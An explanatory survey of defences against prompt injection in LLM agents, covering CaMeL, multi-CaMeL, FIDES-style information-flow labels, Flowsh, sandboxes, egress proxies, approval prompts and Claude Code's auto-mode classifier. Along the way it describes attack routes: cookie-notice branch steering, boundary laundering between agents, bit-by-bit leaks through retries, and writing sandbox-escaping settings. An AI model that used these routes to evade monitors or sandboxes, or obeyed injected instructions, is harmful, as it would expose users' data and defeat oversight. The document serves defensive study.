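About half of each computer-use plan consisted of fallbacks that never ran. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the computer, the agent kept 57% of its unprotected performance when a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, and 28% on a single attempt. Achieving the higher figure in practice would require a way to recognise the successful attempt, and on a real computer the failed attempts would also have had effects.

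Foerster and colleagues found that the planner's ability mattered far more than the screen-reading model's. They expect better planners to narrow the gap. That seems right for tasks that only require foresight, such as coping with a pop-up. A better planner wouldn't help with Alice's list, because it still wouldn't have the missing information.

Attackers can also target the plan's branches, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. A plan for almost any website includes a step that dismisses the cookie notice if there is one. They showed that an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could get the agent to click it and send the agent to the attacker's site. Every step was in the plan, so the interpreter allowed it. They tried comparing the screen with the page's code and consulting a second model, but attacks got past both checks. CaMeL's policies can't easily prevent this,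 because they would have to specify which mouse clicks to allow.

### Agents that call other agents

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, with one that takes the user's request and delegates parts of it to specialists. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that such a group isn't safe even if every member runs CaMeL.

In one example, a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent all run on GPT-5.2, with CaMeL's policies turned off. The user asks them to summarize the job applicants and send the summary to Julie on Slack. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database.

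1. The database agent fetches the records. Its privileged model never sees them.
2. The coordinator stores the result and has its quarantined model summarise it. The coordinator's privileged model doesn't see the records either.
3. The coordinator's program inserts the summary into a request to the notification agent.
4. The notification agent treats that request as coming from its user, so its privileged model reads all of it, including the planted instruction. It writes a plan that messages Julie and also emails the data to an outsider.

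Although each agent followed its own plan exactly, the attacker's text became trusted when it passed from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

They also prove that this problem arises in any hierarchy of two or more agents that has at least one tool returning untrusted data and lets agents pass the result of one call into a later one. The agent with that tool must have another agent below or above it. It can send the result to an agent below, or return it to the agent above, which can include it in its next request. Either way, some user request will lead an agent to plan from untrusted text.

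The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into a message containing instructions and variables containing data. The receiving agent's privileged model reads the message but can use the variables only by name. The interpreter refuses any request whose message depends on a tool's output. Tags stay attached to the variables, so the receiving agent can apply the same policies to them. The coordinator would now attach the summary as a variable and ask the notification agent to send "the provided content" to Julie.

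To test this, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among specialist agents and ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
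| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past CaMeL in the individual agents was a case of boundary laundering. The drop from 0.2% to zero looks small because the benchmark used a fixed set of attacks, none of them written to exploit the gap between agents. An attacker who knew about the gap would target it, so the worked example and the proof are better reasons to close it than the benchmark averages.

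Closing the gap lowers task success only slightly more than CaMeL already does. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, CaMeL lowered it by 13.4 points and multi-CaMeL by another 0.85.

Most of the failures came from committing to a plan too early. An ordinary agent that sees an unexpected result can make another call, whereas a CaMeL agent can only follow branches it has already written. In several cases, a specialist couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones. The coordinator's program had no step for detecting the substitution, so it continued. Peters-Gill and colleagues also had to document the exact format of every tool's output, because the planner writes code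 to process results it has never seen.

Multi-CaMeL guarantees only that untrusted data can't add steps to anyone's plan. The tests used no data policies, so an attacker could still have falsified the summary that Julie received. The guarantee also depends on the interpreter tracking every dependency, and CaMeL's interpreter can miss one when untrusted data decides which branch runs. The design covers agents arranged in a tree, where each takes requests from a single superior. When agents share a memory or exchange messages freely, it is much less clear which messages should count as instructions, and Peters-Gill and colleagues leave that case open.

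## Tracking where data came from and who may see it

A fixed plan stops an attacker from adding steps, but it also stops the agent from responding to what it reads. Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa and colleagues presented in 2025, lets the agent choose one call at a time, like an ordinary agent. Software labels every piece of data with how far it can be trusted and who may read it, and these labels limit which calls the agent may make. For example, an agent that has read a stranger's email can keep working but may no longer be able to send money.

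Computer scientists call this approach information-flow control, and it goes back to the 1970s. CaMeL's tags are one version of it. Costa and colleagues defined the rules for FIDES precisely enough to show what the labels do and don't protect.

### Labels and how they combine

A FIDES label has two parts. The integrity part is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The confidentiality part lists the people who may read the data, though simpler systems use only two levels, public (L, for low) and secret (H, for high).

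Agents constantly combine data, so the software needs a rule for labelling the result. The rule is the join, written $\sqcup$, which keeps the restrictions of both inputs and adds no others. Anything that depends partly on untrusted data is untrusted:

$$\mathbf{T} \sqcup \mathbf{U} = \mathbf{U}$$

For confidentiality, the join keeps only the readers that both lists have in common (their intersection, written $\cap$). If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, a summary of both may go only to B and C:

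$$\{A,B,C\} \sqcup \{B,C,D\} = \{B,C\}$$

A isn't allowed to read the second document, and D isn't allowed to read the first. Because a join never removes a restriction, an agent can't make a secret public by rewording or translating it.

The same rule catches leaks that involve no attacker. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an assistant to reply to the unanswered emails in an inbox. One, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who wants the figures but isn't authorised to see them yet. Once the assistant has read both emails, only the readers in {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex} may see anything it writes, so it can't reply to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the assistant could send the reply automatically.

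### The tracked loop

FIDES adds labels to the ordinary agent loop of model output, tool call and result.

1. The application labels the system message and the user's request as trusted and public.
2. It sends the conversation to the model and labels the output with the join of everything the model received.
3. If the output is a tool call, the application checks the labels on the call and its arguments against the policy.
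4. It runs the call if the check succeeds and refuses it otherwise.
5. It labels the result with the join of the labels on the call, the arguments and any stored data the tool read. Data that the tool changed gets the same label.
6. It adds the result to the conversation, and the loop continues.

In step 2, the software makes the deliberately crude assumption that every part of the input influenced the model's answer, because nobody can reliably tell which parts did. It also chooses the label without using the model's output, so an attacker who fully controls that output still can't give it a better label.

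However, the labels on incoming data have to be right. Costa and colleagues infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared the email more widely.

### Two policies

FIDES has two basic policies. The policy for consequential actions, such as sending money or deleting a file, allows a call only if the decision to make it and all its arguments come from trusted data. If $\ell_f$ is the label on the call and $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$ are the labels on its arguments, the condition is

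$$\ell_f \sqcup \ell_1 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n = (\mathbf{T}, \_)$$

where the underscore means that any list of readers will do.

The confidentiality policy allows data to go only to people who may read it. If $S$ is the set of permitted readers and $R$ is the set of people who would receive the data, the condition is

$$R \subseteq S$$

Suppose the top email in the user's mailbox was a private message from a colleague. The attacker is not among its permitted readers, so the confidentiality policy blocks the forwarding call. The policy only limits the harm an injection can do and doesn't stop the injection, because the attacker could still make the agent send the email back to the colleague.

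A developer can require a call to satisfy both policies or accept one that satisfies either. Accepting either lets users share their own data. For example, the agent can send the manager a document that the manager has never seen, because the decision came from a trusted request. If untrusted text could have influenced the decision, the agent can send data only to people who already have permission to read it. Researchers call this robust declassification.

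### One email taints the whole conversation

In the Project X task, an ordinary agent with these policies would fail. The search results include the attacker's email, and the model receives the whole conversation each time it produces output, so everything it writes afterward is untrusted. The policies block the attacker's forwarding call, but they also block the summary for the manager, who did not receive all the emails. Later requests in the same conversation have the same problem, even if they are unrelated to email.

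*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the extreme case as label explosion, in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. It suggests, among other things, replacing fixed labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each source, but estimates can be wrong. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested a taint tracker for agents called NeuroTaint. It detected 37 of 40 cases in which data had influenced only the agent's choice of what to do. It also raised false alarms in all 14 cases in a group where several sources covered overlapping topics. If a monitor relied on such a tracker, each of the three missed cases could become a way around the policy.

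Costa and colleagues mention a safer way to narrow a label. Software first identifies the messages that seem to have mattered, then has the model write a new answer from those messages alone. The narrower label is correct even if the software chose the messages poorly, because the model didn't receive anything else.

FIDES avoids most tainting by hiding data in variables, an idea from the Dual LLM pattern. When a tool returns a result, the software compares each field's label with the conversation's label. If adding a field would make the conversation's label more restrictive, the software stores the field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. For example, the planning model might see an email's date but only a variable name in place of its body.

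When the planner uses a variable as an argument, the software replaces it with its stored content and label before checking the call. A trusted call can therefore contain an untrusted message. For example, a policy can require an email's recipient to come from trusted data but allow its text to come from any source.

The planner can also open a variable if it can't continue without reading the contents. The conversation then permanently takes on the variable's label, and some calls are no longer available. CaMeL's planner can't do this because its plan is already complete.

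*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) gives the model that reads untrusted data a label recording every source it has read. This model may call tools, unlike its counterpart in the Dual LLM pattern, which has none. After it fetches a page from an unknown website, it can still make calls that accept untrusted input, but it gets an error if it tries to write to a place reserved for the user's own data.

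### Letting the planner learn a yes or no

Two tasks from Costa and colleagues show how variables work. In the first, the user asks the agent to summarize the top three emails and send the summary to someone on Slack. As in the Dual LLM pattern, the quarantined model writes the summary and the planner sends it using its variable name. The planner has seen no untrusted text, so the decision to send is trusted. One of the emails could still contain an instruction that makes the quarantined model write an empty summary. A stricter policy could require the Slack message to be trusted too, but then the agent could never send a summary of outside email.

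In the other task, the user asks the agent to check the top three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. This is harder because the planner needs information from the emails to determine whether to create the event.

1. The planner reads the emails, which again go into a variable.
2. It asks the quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request and allows only true or false as an answer. Constrained decoding enforces this.
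3. It opens the answer.
4. If the answer is true, it asks the quarantined model to extract the meeting's details into a record with fixed fields.
5. It creates the event from that record without reading it.

The answer in step 3 comes from untrusted emails, so a strict policy would block step 5. FIDES therefore adds the type of the data to its label and ranks types by how much information they can carry:

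$$\text{bool} \sqsubseteq \text{enum} \sqsubseteq \text{string}$$

Here "bool" is true or false, "enum" is a choice from a fixed list, and "string" is free text. A developer can write a policy that accepts an untrusted bool but not an untrusted string, so the emails can affect the choice of actions by at most one bit. An enum value chosen from $k$ options carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits, or three bits for eight options.

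An attacker can still choose that bit and the details of the event, as with a branch in a CaMeL plan. But the attacker can't turn the calendar task into a payment, because neither answer leads to one.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence based entirely on narrow types. The quarantined model may pass the planner numbers, true-or-false answers and choices from a fixed list, but no free text. In an online shopping agent, for example, the quarantined model reads a customer's review and gives the planner only two whole numbers, one for how strongly the review supports the product (from 0 to 10) and one for how relevant it is.

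They also built an agent that fixes software bugs. Its planner can't read the bug reports, but it can receive the line number, the kind of bug, and the file name, which has to come from a fixed list. In a project with thousands of files, these details are much more useful to the planner than a variable it can't open.

Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists, because a long enough series of numbers could encode a message. A single whole number of unlimited size could also encode one, so developers should restrict the range too, as the shopping agent does with its scores. The attack success rate for prompt injection fell to zero in the three case studies, but Jacob and colleagues don't count misleading values as injections. A seller who posts fake praise can still get a score of 10 and cause the agent to buy the wrong product.

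### Leaks through the choice of action

An agent can reveal a secret without sending it to anyone. Suppose a user asks an agent to read a confidential sales report and order a cake if the team met its target. The order contains nothing from the report, but a baker who knows about the arrangement can learn the result from it. If no order arrives, the baker learns that the team missed its target, even though the agent made no tool call that a monitor could check.

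Two definitions separate this kind of leak from the direct kind. Let $d_1 =_{\mathbf{L}} d_2$ mean that two versions of the stored data contain the same public information, though their secrets may differ. Let $P(d)$ be the data after the agent has finished its work. The agent satisfies non-interference if

$$d_1 =_{\mathbf{L}} d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; P(d_1) =_{\mathbf{L}} P(d_2)$$

In words, changing only the secrets never changes anything public. The cake order violates this condition.

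Explicit secrecy, the property that FIDES guarantees, considers one possible sequence of actions at a time. Let $g$ describe how a particular sequence changes the data. For every sequence that the agent could carry out, the requirement is

$$d_1 =_{\mathbf{L}} d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_{\mathbf{L}} g(d_2)$$

The sequence is the same on both sides, so the definition doesn't cover what an observer could learn from the agent's choice of sequence. The cake task can satisfy explicit secrecy because placing the order has the same public effect whatever the report contains.

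The definition comes from *Explicit Secrecy*, in which Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues set out to state exactly what taint tracking protects. Their example is a short program that sets a public variable to 1 if a secret is zero and to 2 otherwise, then prints the variable. Neither assignment copies the secret, but the output reveals whether it is zero.

Explicit secrecy is usually easier to satisfy than non-interference, but non-interference doesn't always imply it. For example, a program might print the secret if it is zero and print zero otherwise. The output is always zero and reveals nothing, so the program satisfies non-interference. But it violates explicit secrecy because one of its paths prints the secret directly.

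Costa and colleagues chose the weaker guarantee because they consider non-interference too restrictive for agents. Under non-interference, once an agent had called a tool that might read a secret, it could no longer call any tool that might change something public. TaintDroid, which tracks private data on Android phones, makes the same compromise. The weaker guarantee also doesn't cover information leaked through signals such as the timing of calls and the size of network packets.

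A single yes-or-no answer is often harmless, but an attacker who can ask repeatedly may learn much more. *The LLMbda Calculus* shows how this could happen in CaMeL, even though CaMeL is designed to track how secrets affect a program's branches. CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program assigns a new value to that variable. If a secret causes the program to skip an assignment, the variable keeps its old public label, even though its value now depends on the secret.

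A similar problem arises when a policy blocks a CaMeL program and the surrounding software tries again. Whether the policy blocks the program can depend on a secret, and the labels don't cover the code that handles retries. Each attempt can then reveal another bit of the secret. A bank balance below about a million dollars, in whole dollars, takes 20 bits, since $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576.

*The LLMbda Calculus* proposes a programming language for agents in which a program stops if a branch that depends on secret data is about to change the label of a public conversation. Developers can make exceptions for untrusted data, but they must write each one as a visible instruction in the program. The language comes with machine-checked proofs. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in it resisted attacks in all but 2 of 1,296 runs.

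The paper also criticises FIDES for accepting untrusted data of a narrow type. A reviewer looking at one run can't tell whether a true-or-false value was the harmless exception the developer intended or a leak that happened to have the same type. The objection is fair, but it applies to an optional feature that Costa and colleagues left out of their tests.

### The AgentDojo results

Costa and colleagues tested three planners on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals, with GPT-4o as the model. The basic planner reads everything directly. The variable-only planner keeps untrusted data in variables it can't inspect. The third, FIDES, can query a quarantined model or open a variable. The table gives the number of successful injections.

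| Planner | Policies off | Policies on |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 152 | 0 |
| Variables only | 0 | 0 |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 |

Without its policies, FIDES let 21 injections through, about as many as the 20 that got past Tool Filter, a defence in which the model discards unneeded tools before it starts. The 21 could succeed because nothing stopped the planner from opening a malicious variable and then acting on it. With the policies on, even the basic planner was secure. The variables mainly help the agent get more work done under the same rules.

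AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted slightly more successful attacks, including three against FIDES with its policies on. Costa and colleagues reviewed these cases by hand and removed them. The removed cases, taken across all the planners, included calls that AgentDojo had counted even though the policy blocked them. In others, the attacker achieved something the policy allowed, such as creating a calendar event with no guests, or only changed the text of an answer, as when one attack made the assistant recommend a particular place to visit. The zeros therefore mean that no attack broke the policies, but an attacker could still influence what the assistant told the user.

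The next table shows the share of user tasks completed when there was no attack. The last column shows results for o1, an OpenAI model with stronger reasoning than GPT-4o.

| Suite | Basic, policies off | Basic, policies on | FIDES, policies on | FIDES with o1, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 56.2% |
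| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 54.3% |

Turning on the policies cut the basic planner's banking result from 98.8% to 37.5%. FIDES recovered some of the loss, and its average task completion rate across the four suites was 8 percentage points higher than the basic planner's under the same policies. When both planners used o1, the advantage grew to 16 points.

Travel was the exception. Many of its tasks use tools that the policies allow after the agent has read untrusted data, as long as no secrets leak, so the policies didn't lower the basic planner's score. FIDES did worse because GPT-4o often mishandled variables. Switching to o1 fixed much of this and raised FIDES's score from 41% to 68%.

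In banking, the stronger model gained less than four points because the right actions depend on untrusted data in 43.8% of the tasks, as when a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a file. Reading the file taints the conversation, and the policy then blocks the payment as intended. The plan doesn't depend on untrusted data in the other 56.2% of tasks. FIDES with o1 completed exactly that share, though not necessarily the same tasks. A better model can't complete many more unless the policy changes or the user helps.

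The attack in these tests was a fixed template that names the tools the agent has. Nasr and colleagues showed that stopping a fixed attack every time is weak evidence that a guardrail is secure. The better argument for FIDES is that the code that checks a policy never interprets the attacker's text, so cleverer wording may deceive the planner but doesn't change a label. This argument holds provided that the labels and policies are right.

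That condition was easy to meet in the AgentDojo benchmark. Costa and colleagues marked a type of field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels covered every place where an attack could appear. A company can't label its data this way because it doesn't know which fields future attacks will use.

The policies in the tests were also looser than the one in the formula. For consequential actions, they checked whether the decision to make the call was trusted but ignored the labels on the call's arguments. If a user asked the agent to pay an invoice, these policies would allow the payment even if an attacker had written the account number. FIDES can enforce the stricter rule, but the account number would then have to come from a trusted source.

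### Planning around the labels

A planner that doesn't know the policies may open a variable unnecessarily and find its next call blocked. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces Prudentia, a successor to FIDES that includes each tool's policy in the tool's description and shows the planner the label of its own conversation. Before opening a variable, the planner has to explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it expects to make afterwards.

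Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse untrusted data, which changes its label to trusted. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each requiring a consequential action. If the agent opens the email without endorsement, it needs ten separate approvals. If the user endorses the email first, the agent needs only that one decision. But an endorsement covers the whole email, so any malicious line the user overlooks also becomes a trusted instruction.

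Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to information-flow control. Those comparisons tested a protected agent working without human help against an unprotected agent that could take any action without asking. Real products often require approval for consequential actions, so the tests should count how many tasks each agent completes without human help. The table gives the results for AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini.

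| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, approval for every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

By this measure, labels make an agent more useful because they identify actions that don't need a person's attention. The argument doesn't apply to a company that already lets its agents act without approval, because labels would add interruptions.

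On WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, no attack succeeded against Prudentia, and Prudentia needed no approvals. Attacks hijacked the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and website. However, the user tasks were especially easy for this design because they involved posting a comment or voting for a post, neither of which requires the planner to read what other people wrote.

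### Labels for shell commands

Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, extend the approach of FIDES to shell commands by tracking what each one reads as it runs. The label of a command $c$ is

$$\ell(c) = \ell_{\text{context}} \sqcup \bigsqcup_{f \in F(c)} \ell(f) \sqcup \bigsqcup_{e \in E(c)} \ell(e)$$

where $\ell_{\text{context}}$ is the label of the agent's conversation, $F(c)$ is the set of files the command opens, and $E(c)$ is the set of servers it contacts. If the planner passes variables to the command, their labels join the total too.

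Like Tether, Flowsh checks network requests and changes to files before they take effect. It stores labels with the files, so the labels last from one conversation to the next. If an agent saves a web page on Monday and a new conversation opens the file on Friday, the contents are still labeled untrusted.

The tracking is cautious and sometimes too broad. Opening a file counts as reading all of it, and one label covers everything from a given server. GitHub, for example, hosts both a company's own code and text from strangers, so a single label will often be wrong for part of the site.

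Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh against a much stronger attacker than the fixed template in the FIDES study. The attacker took complete control of the model's output as soon as the malicious text reached the model, so the results don't depend on how well the model resists manipulation. With no person available to approve anything, none of 40 attacks on Flowsh succeeded, compared with all 51 against an unrestricted shell and 3 of 39 against a conventional sandbox with fixed limits.

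Flowsh completed 58.8% of the runs on office-style tasks without approvals, compared with 94.1% for the unrestricted shell. It completed all 24 runs in which the task needed only trusted data or only public data, but only 6 of the 27 in which the task combined untrusted data with secrets. A hijacked agent could also do the most damage in these combined tasks, because the untrusted data can carry instructions to leak the secrets.

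When a simulated user answered approval requests, Flowsh completed 88.2% of the runs with an average of 1.2 requests per completed task. The unrestricted shell needed 6.7 requests when every action that couldn't be guaranteed safe required approval. The simulated user always answered correctly, so the experiment doesn't show whether real people would recognise an attack. With Flowsh, tasks took 17% to 34% longer and agents used 17% to 55% more tokens.

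### Microsoft's first releases

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental version of FIDES that developers can try in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. A developer labels each data source and specifies what each tool will accept. The framework hides untrusted results in variables by default and checks the policies before a tool runs.

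Microsoft illustrates this kind of tracking with an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker's report tells the agent to read a file of passwords and post it as a public comment. The agent may read both the report and the file, but once it reads the file, its conversation contains private data. The commenting tool accepts only public data, so the framework blocks the comment or asks the user about it. The framework also prevents the agent from changing project files after the agent has read the report.

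GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, can now label its results. According to Microsoft, it marks material from public repositories as public and untrusted, and material from private ones as private and trusted. Treating everything in a private repository as trusted is risky, since employees may copy in outside code or a customer's bug report. An experimental setting in GitHub's command-line agent enforces policies based on these labels, but it doesn't yet cover every tool.

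The default in Agent Framework carries a larger risk because the framework treats a tool's results as trusted and public if a developer forgets to label the tool. An unlabelled tool that reads customer emails could pass an attacker's instructions to the planner as trusted text, and every later policy check would rely on that mistake. This default reverses Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse access by default. Microsoft is considering treating unlabelled data as untrusted instead, which would block more legitimate work at first but make missing labels much easier to notice.

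## Sandboxes, network limits and approval prompts

Labels and tool policies protect an agent only if someone has described the data and the tools correctly. An operating system can limit an agent without interpreting its actions. If the agent's process has no permission to open a file of passwords, it can't read them, whatever command it runs and whoever suggested the command. Such limits are especially useful for shell commands, whose effects a monitor can rarely predict.

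In May 2026, Anthropic described how it limits three of its products this way and what had gone wrong. Its engineers distinguish how likely a failure is from how much damage one failure could do. Better models and safeguards make failures less likely, but the possible damage grows every time an agent gets access to something new. Sandboxes and network limits cap that damage.

### What each limit blocks

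A program opens a file or contacts a server by making a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. In a process sandbox, the kernel blocks any request that breaks one of a list of rules. The rules also apply to every program that the sandboxed program starts, so a forbidden command is still blocked when it runs inside a script.

A container gives the program its own view of the files, processes and network. The program can't see a file on the computer unless someone has shared it with the container. But its system calls still go to the computer's kernel, and a flaw in that kernel could let the program escape the container. gVisor, software for running containers more safely, handles most system calls itself and rarely involves the computer's kernel. A virtual machine has its own complete operating system, including a kernel, and a program called a hypervisor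 separates the virtual machine from the computer it runs on.

Two other limits use a proxy, a program that passes network traffic along and can inspect or change it on the way.

| Limit | What it blocks | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Files and connections that the rules don't permit | The host's kernel |
| Container | Files, processes and networks outside the container | The host's kernel |
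| gVisor container | The same, plus most direct contact with the host's kernel | gVisor |
| Virtual machine | Everything on the host that nobody has shared with the machine | The hypervisor |
| Restricted file mount | Folders that nobody has shared, and changes to folders shared as read-only | The kernel, or the hypervisor for a virtual machine |
| Egress control | Connections to servers that aren't on a list | A proxy outside the sandbox |
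| Credentials kept outside | Theft of a password or key | A proxy that adds the credential after a request leaves the sandbox |

Stronger isolation usually adds more overhead. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide for developers, rates the overhead of a process sandbox as very low and that of a virtual machine as high. gVisor hardly slows down pure computation, but simple system calls take about twice as long, and programs that constantly open and close files can run 10 to 200 times slower. Some virtual machines are much lighter than the guide's rating suggests. Firecracker, for example, can start in under 125 milliseconds. According to the guide, a virtual machine isn't automatically safer than gVisor, because its security depends on the hypervisor and on the software that imitates hardware.

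File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which announced the sandbox for Claude Code, explains that a hijacked agent with free network access could send out any secret it can read, and one with free file access could tamper with the system until it regained network access. For example, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* warns that if a sandboxed session can write to the locations Claude Code loads its settings from, it can add a setting that runs a program outside the sandbox at the next launch. Those locations therefore have to be read-only, even if the agent may write elsewhere.

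Read-only access stops an agent from changing files, but the agent can still read any secrets in them. Programmers often leave passwords and keys in their project folders, so the developers' guide suggests sharing only the source files that the agent needs.

### The only way out

An egress proxy is useful only if traffic can't bypass it. Some programs ignore their proxy settings and connect directly. The guide's solution is to remove the container's network connection altogether and leave a single channel to the proxy, so direct connections fail.

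The proxy compares the requested domain with a list. Most traffic is encrypted, so an ordinary proxy can read the requested domain name but not the content. Code in the sandbox may be able to disguise a forbidden destination as a permitted one. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can check much more, but someone has to install and manage the certificates it needs.

A proxy can also hold credentials for the agent. The cloud version of Claude Code uses one for GitHub:

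1. The software in the sandbox sends its request with a limited credential made for this purpose.
2. The proxy checks the credential and the operation. For example, it confirms that new code is going to the branch chosen for this session.
3. The proxy attaches the real credential and forwards the request to GitHub.

The real credential never enters the sandbox, so no injected instruction can make the agent reveal it. The agent can still misuse the access the proxy grants, for instance by pushing harmful code to the permitted branch. Someone has to review that branch before anyone merges or deploys the code.

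### A container, a local sandbox and a virtual machine

Anthropic isolates each of its three products differently. Its chat service, claude.ai, runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and the container's files last only for the session. The code can't reach the user's computer, so Anthropic's main concern is protecting its own systems and keeping customers apart. The agent also can't do much, because it has no lasting workspace and none of the user's files except uploads.

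Claude Code runs on a programmer's own computer and needs access to the project's files and a shell. It can run shell commands in a process sandbox built on Seatbelt on macOS or bubblewrap on Linux. Sandboxed commands can write only to the project folder and a few others, and network access is blocked by default.

Claude Cowork does general office work on the user's computer. Most of its users can't read shell commands, so Anthropic didn't want to depend on their judgement. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that contains only the folders the user has shared. The user's credentials stay in the host's password store. For each session, the virtual machine gets a limited token that can expire or be revoked without affecting the user's own login.

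| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | gVisor container | Process sandbox | Virtual machine |
| What a hijacked agent can damage | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | The local project | The shared folders |
| Main cost | Starting a container | Very little delay | Starting a complete operating system |
| What the user has to judge | Nothing | Whether a shell command is safe | Nothing |

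The last row follows Anthropic's own comparison, which is a little generous to Cowork. Its users don't have to approve commands, but they do choose which folders to share and which outside services to connect. A user who shares a folder of every contract the company has signed gives a hijacked agent access to all of them. A careful user can reduce the risk by making a folder read-only, or by letting the agent change files but not delete them. Cowork also has to work out where any shortcut in a shared folder leads before it checks the path, because the shortcut may point outside the folder.

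Cowork's first version kept the whole agent inside the virtual machine. No component outside it could grant an exception, so neither an injected instruction nor a tired user could get one. But when the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all. Anthropic moved the agent loop to the host and left only code execution inside the virtual machine. It considers the loss of security minimal because the code still faces the same file and network limits.

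Anthropic also moved locally installed tool servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some of them have to work with other programs on the host. This change seems more significant because a tool server on the host has the same access as the user's other software. The virtual machine no longer restricts it, so administrators have to decide which servers to trust.

Isolation also hides the agent's activity from the people responsible for monitoring it. Many companies run security software that monitors every program on an employee's computer, but Cowork's virtual machine appears to this software as a single opaque process. Administrators can collect the logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this doesn't replace live monitoring.

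Much of Claude Code runs outside its sandbox. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude's own tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules, and local tool servers run with the user's full access. If the sandbox can't start because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it. When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, usually after an approval prompt or an automated check.

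These defaults don't meet Anderson's requirement that programs be unable to bypass the reference monitor, but users can close most of the gaps. A strict setting disables the retry, and another setting makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox is unavailable. Running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine applies the same limits to its file tools and tool servers as to its commands.

### How people respond to approval prompts

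Claude Code originally read files freely but asked users for approval before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Programmers can usually judge such requests, but within weeks many were paying less attention to them. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported a figure of 97%.

Most requests are probably harmless, which could explain a high approval rate. But users do turn things down when they read them, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. This comparison is only suggestive, because people may reject a plan as a matter of taste.

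In a more direct test, a research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At some point in each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command in 143 cases (13.6%). They caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Even the early figure is far below the 90% that Aljumaily and colleagues assumed for a fresh reviewer in their simulation.

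The testers worked in a test environment and had less to lose than programmers on their own computers, who may be more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it wanted to replace the prompts. But low stakes alone don't easily explain a drop from 17% to 5% within a session, since the stakes were the same throughout.

Many users turn off some or all approval prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules permitted any Python program, which can do almost anything a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all prompts. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to watch the work as a whole and step in when it goes wrong, which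 requires them to notice problems in time.

A sandboxed command that can only change the project folder and can't reach the network has little need for approval, so Claude Code can run it without asking. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%. That figure doesn't measure mistakes, but the testers' results suggest that fewer prompts should lead to fewer careless approvals.

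### Replacing the reviewer with a model

Anthropic has since handed most approvals to a model. In August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most paid individual and team plans. It sends potentially harmful actions to a classifier. If the classifier blocks one, Claude looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user makes the decisions again.

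Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software removes the agent's explanations, so a misled agent can't persuade the classifier to approve a bad action. It also removes tool results, where most injected text would be. If a web page tells the agent to send passwords somewhere, the classifier receives the agent's request to send them to an address the user hadn't mentioned, but not the page itself.

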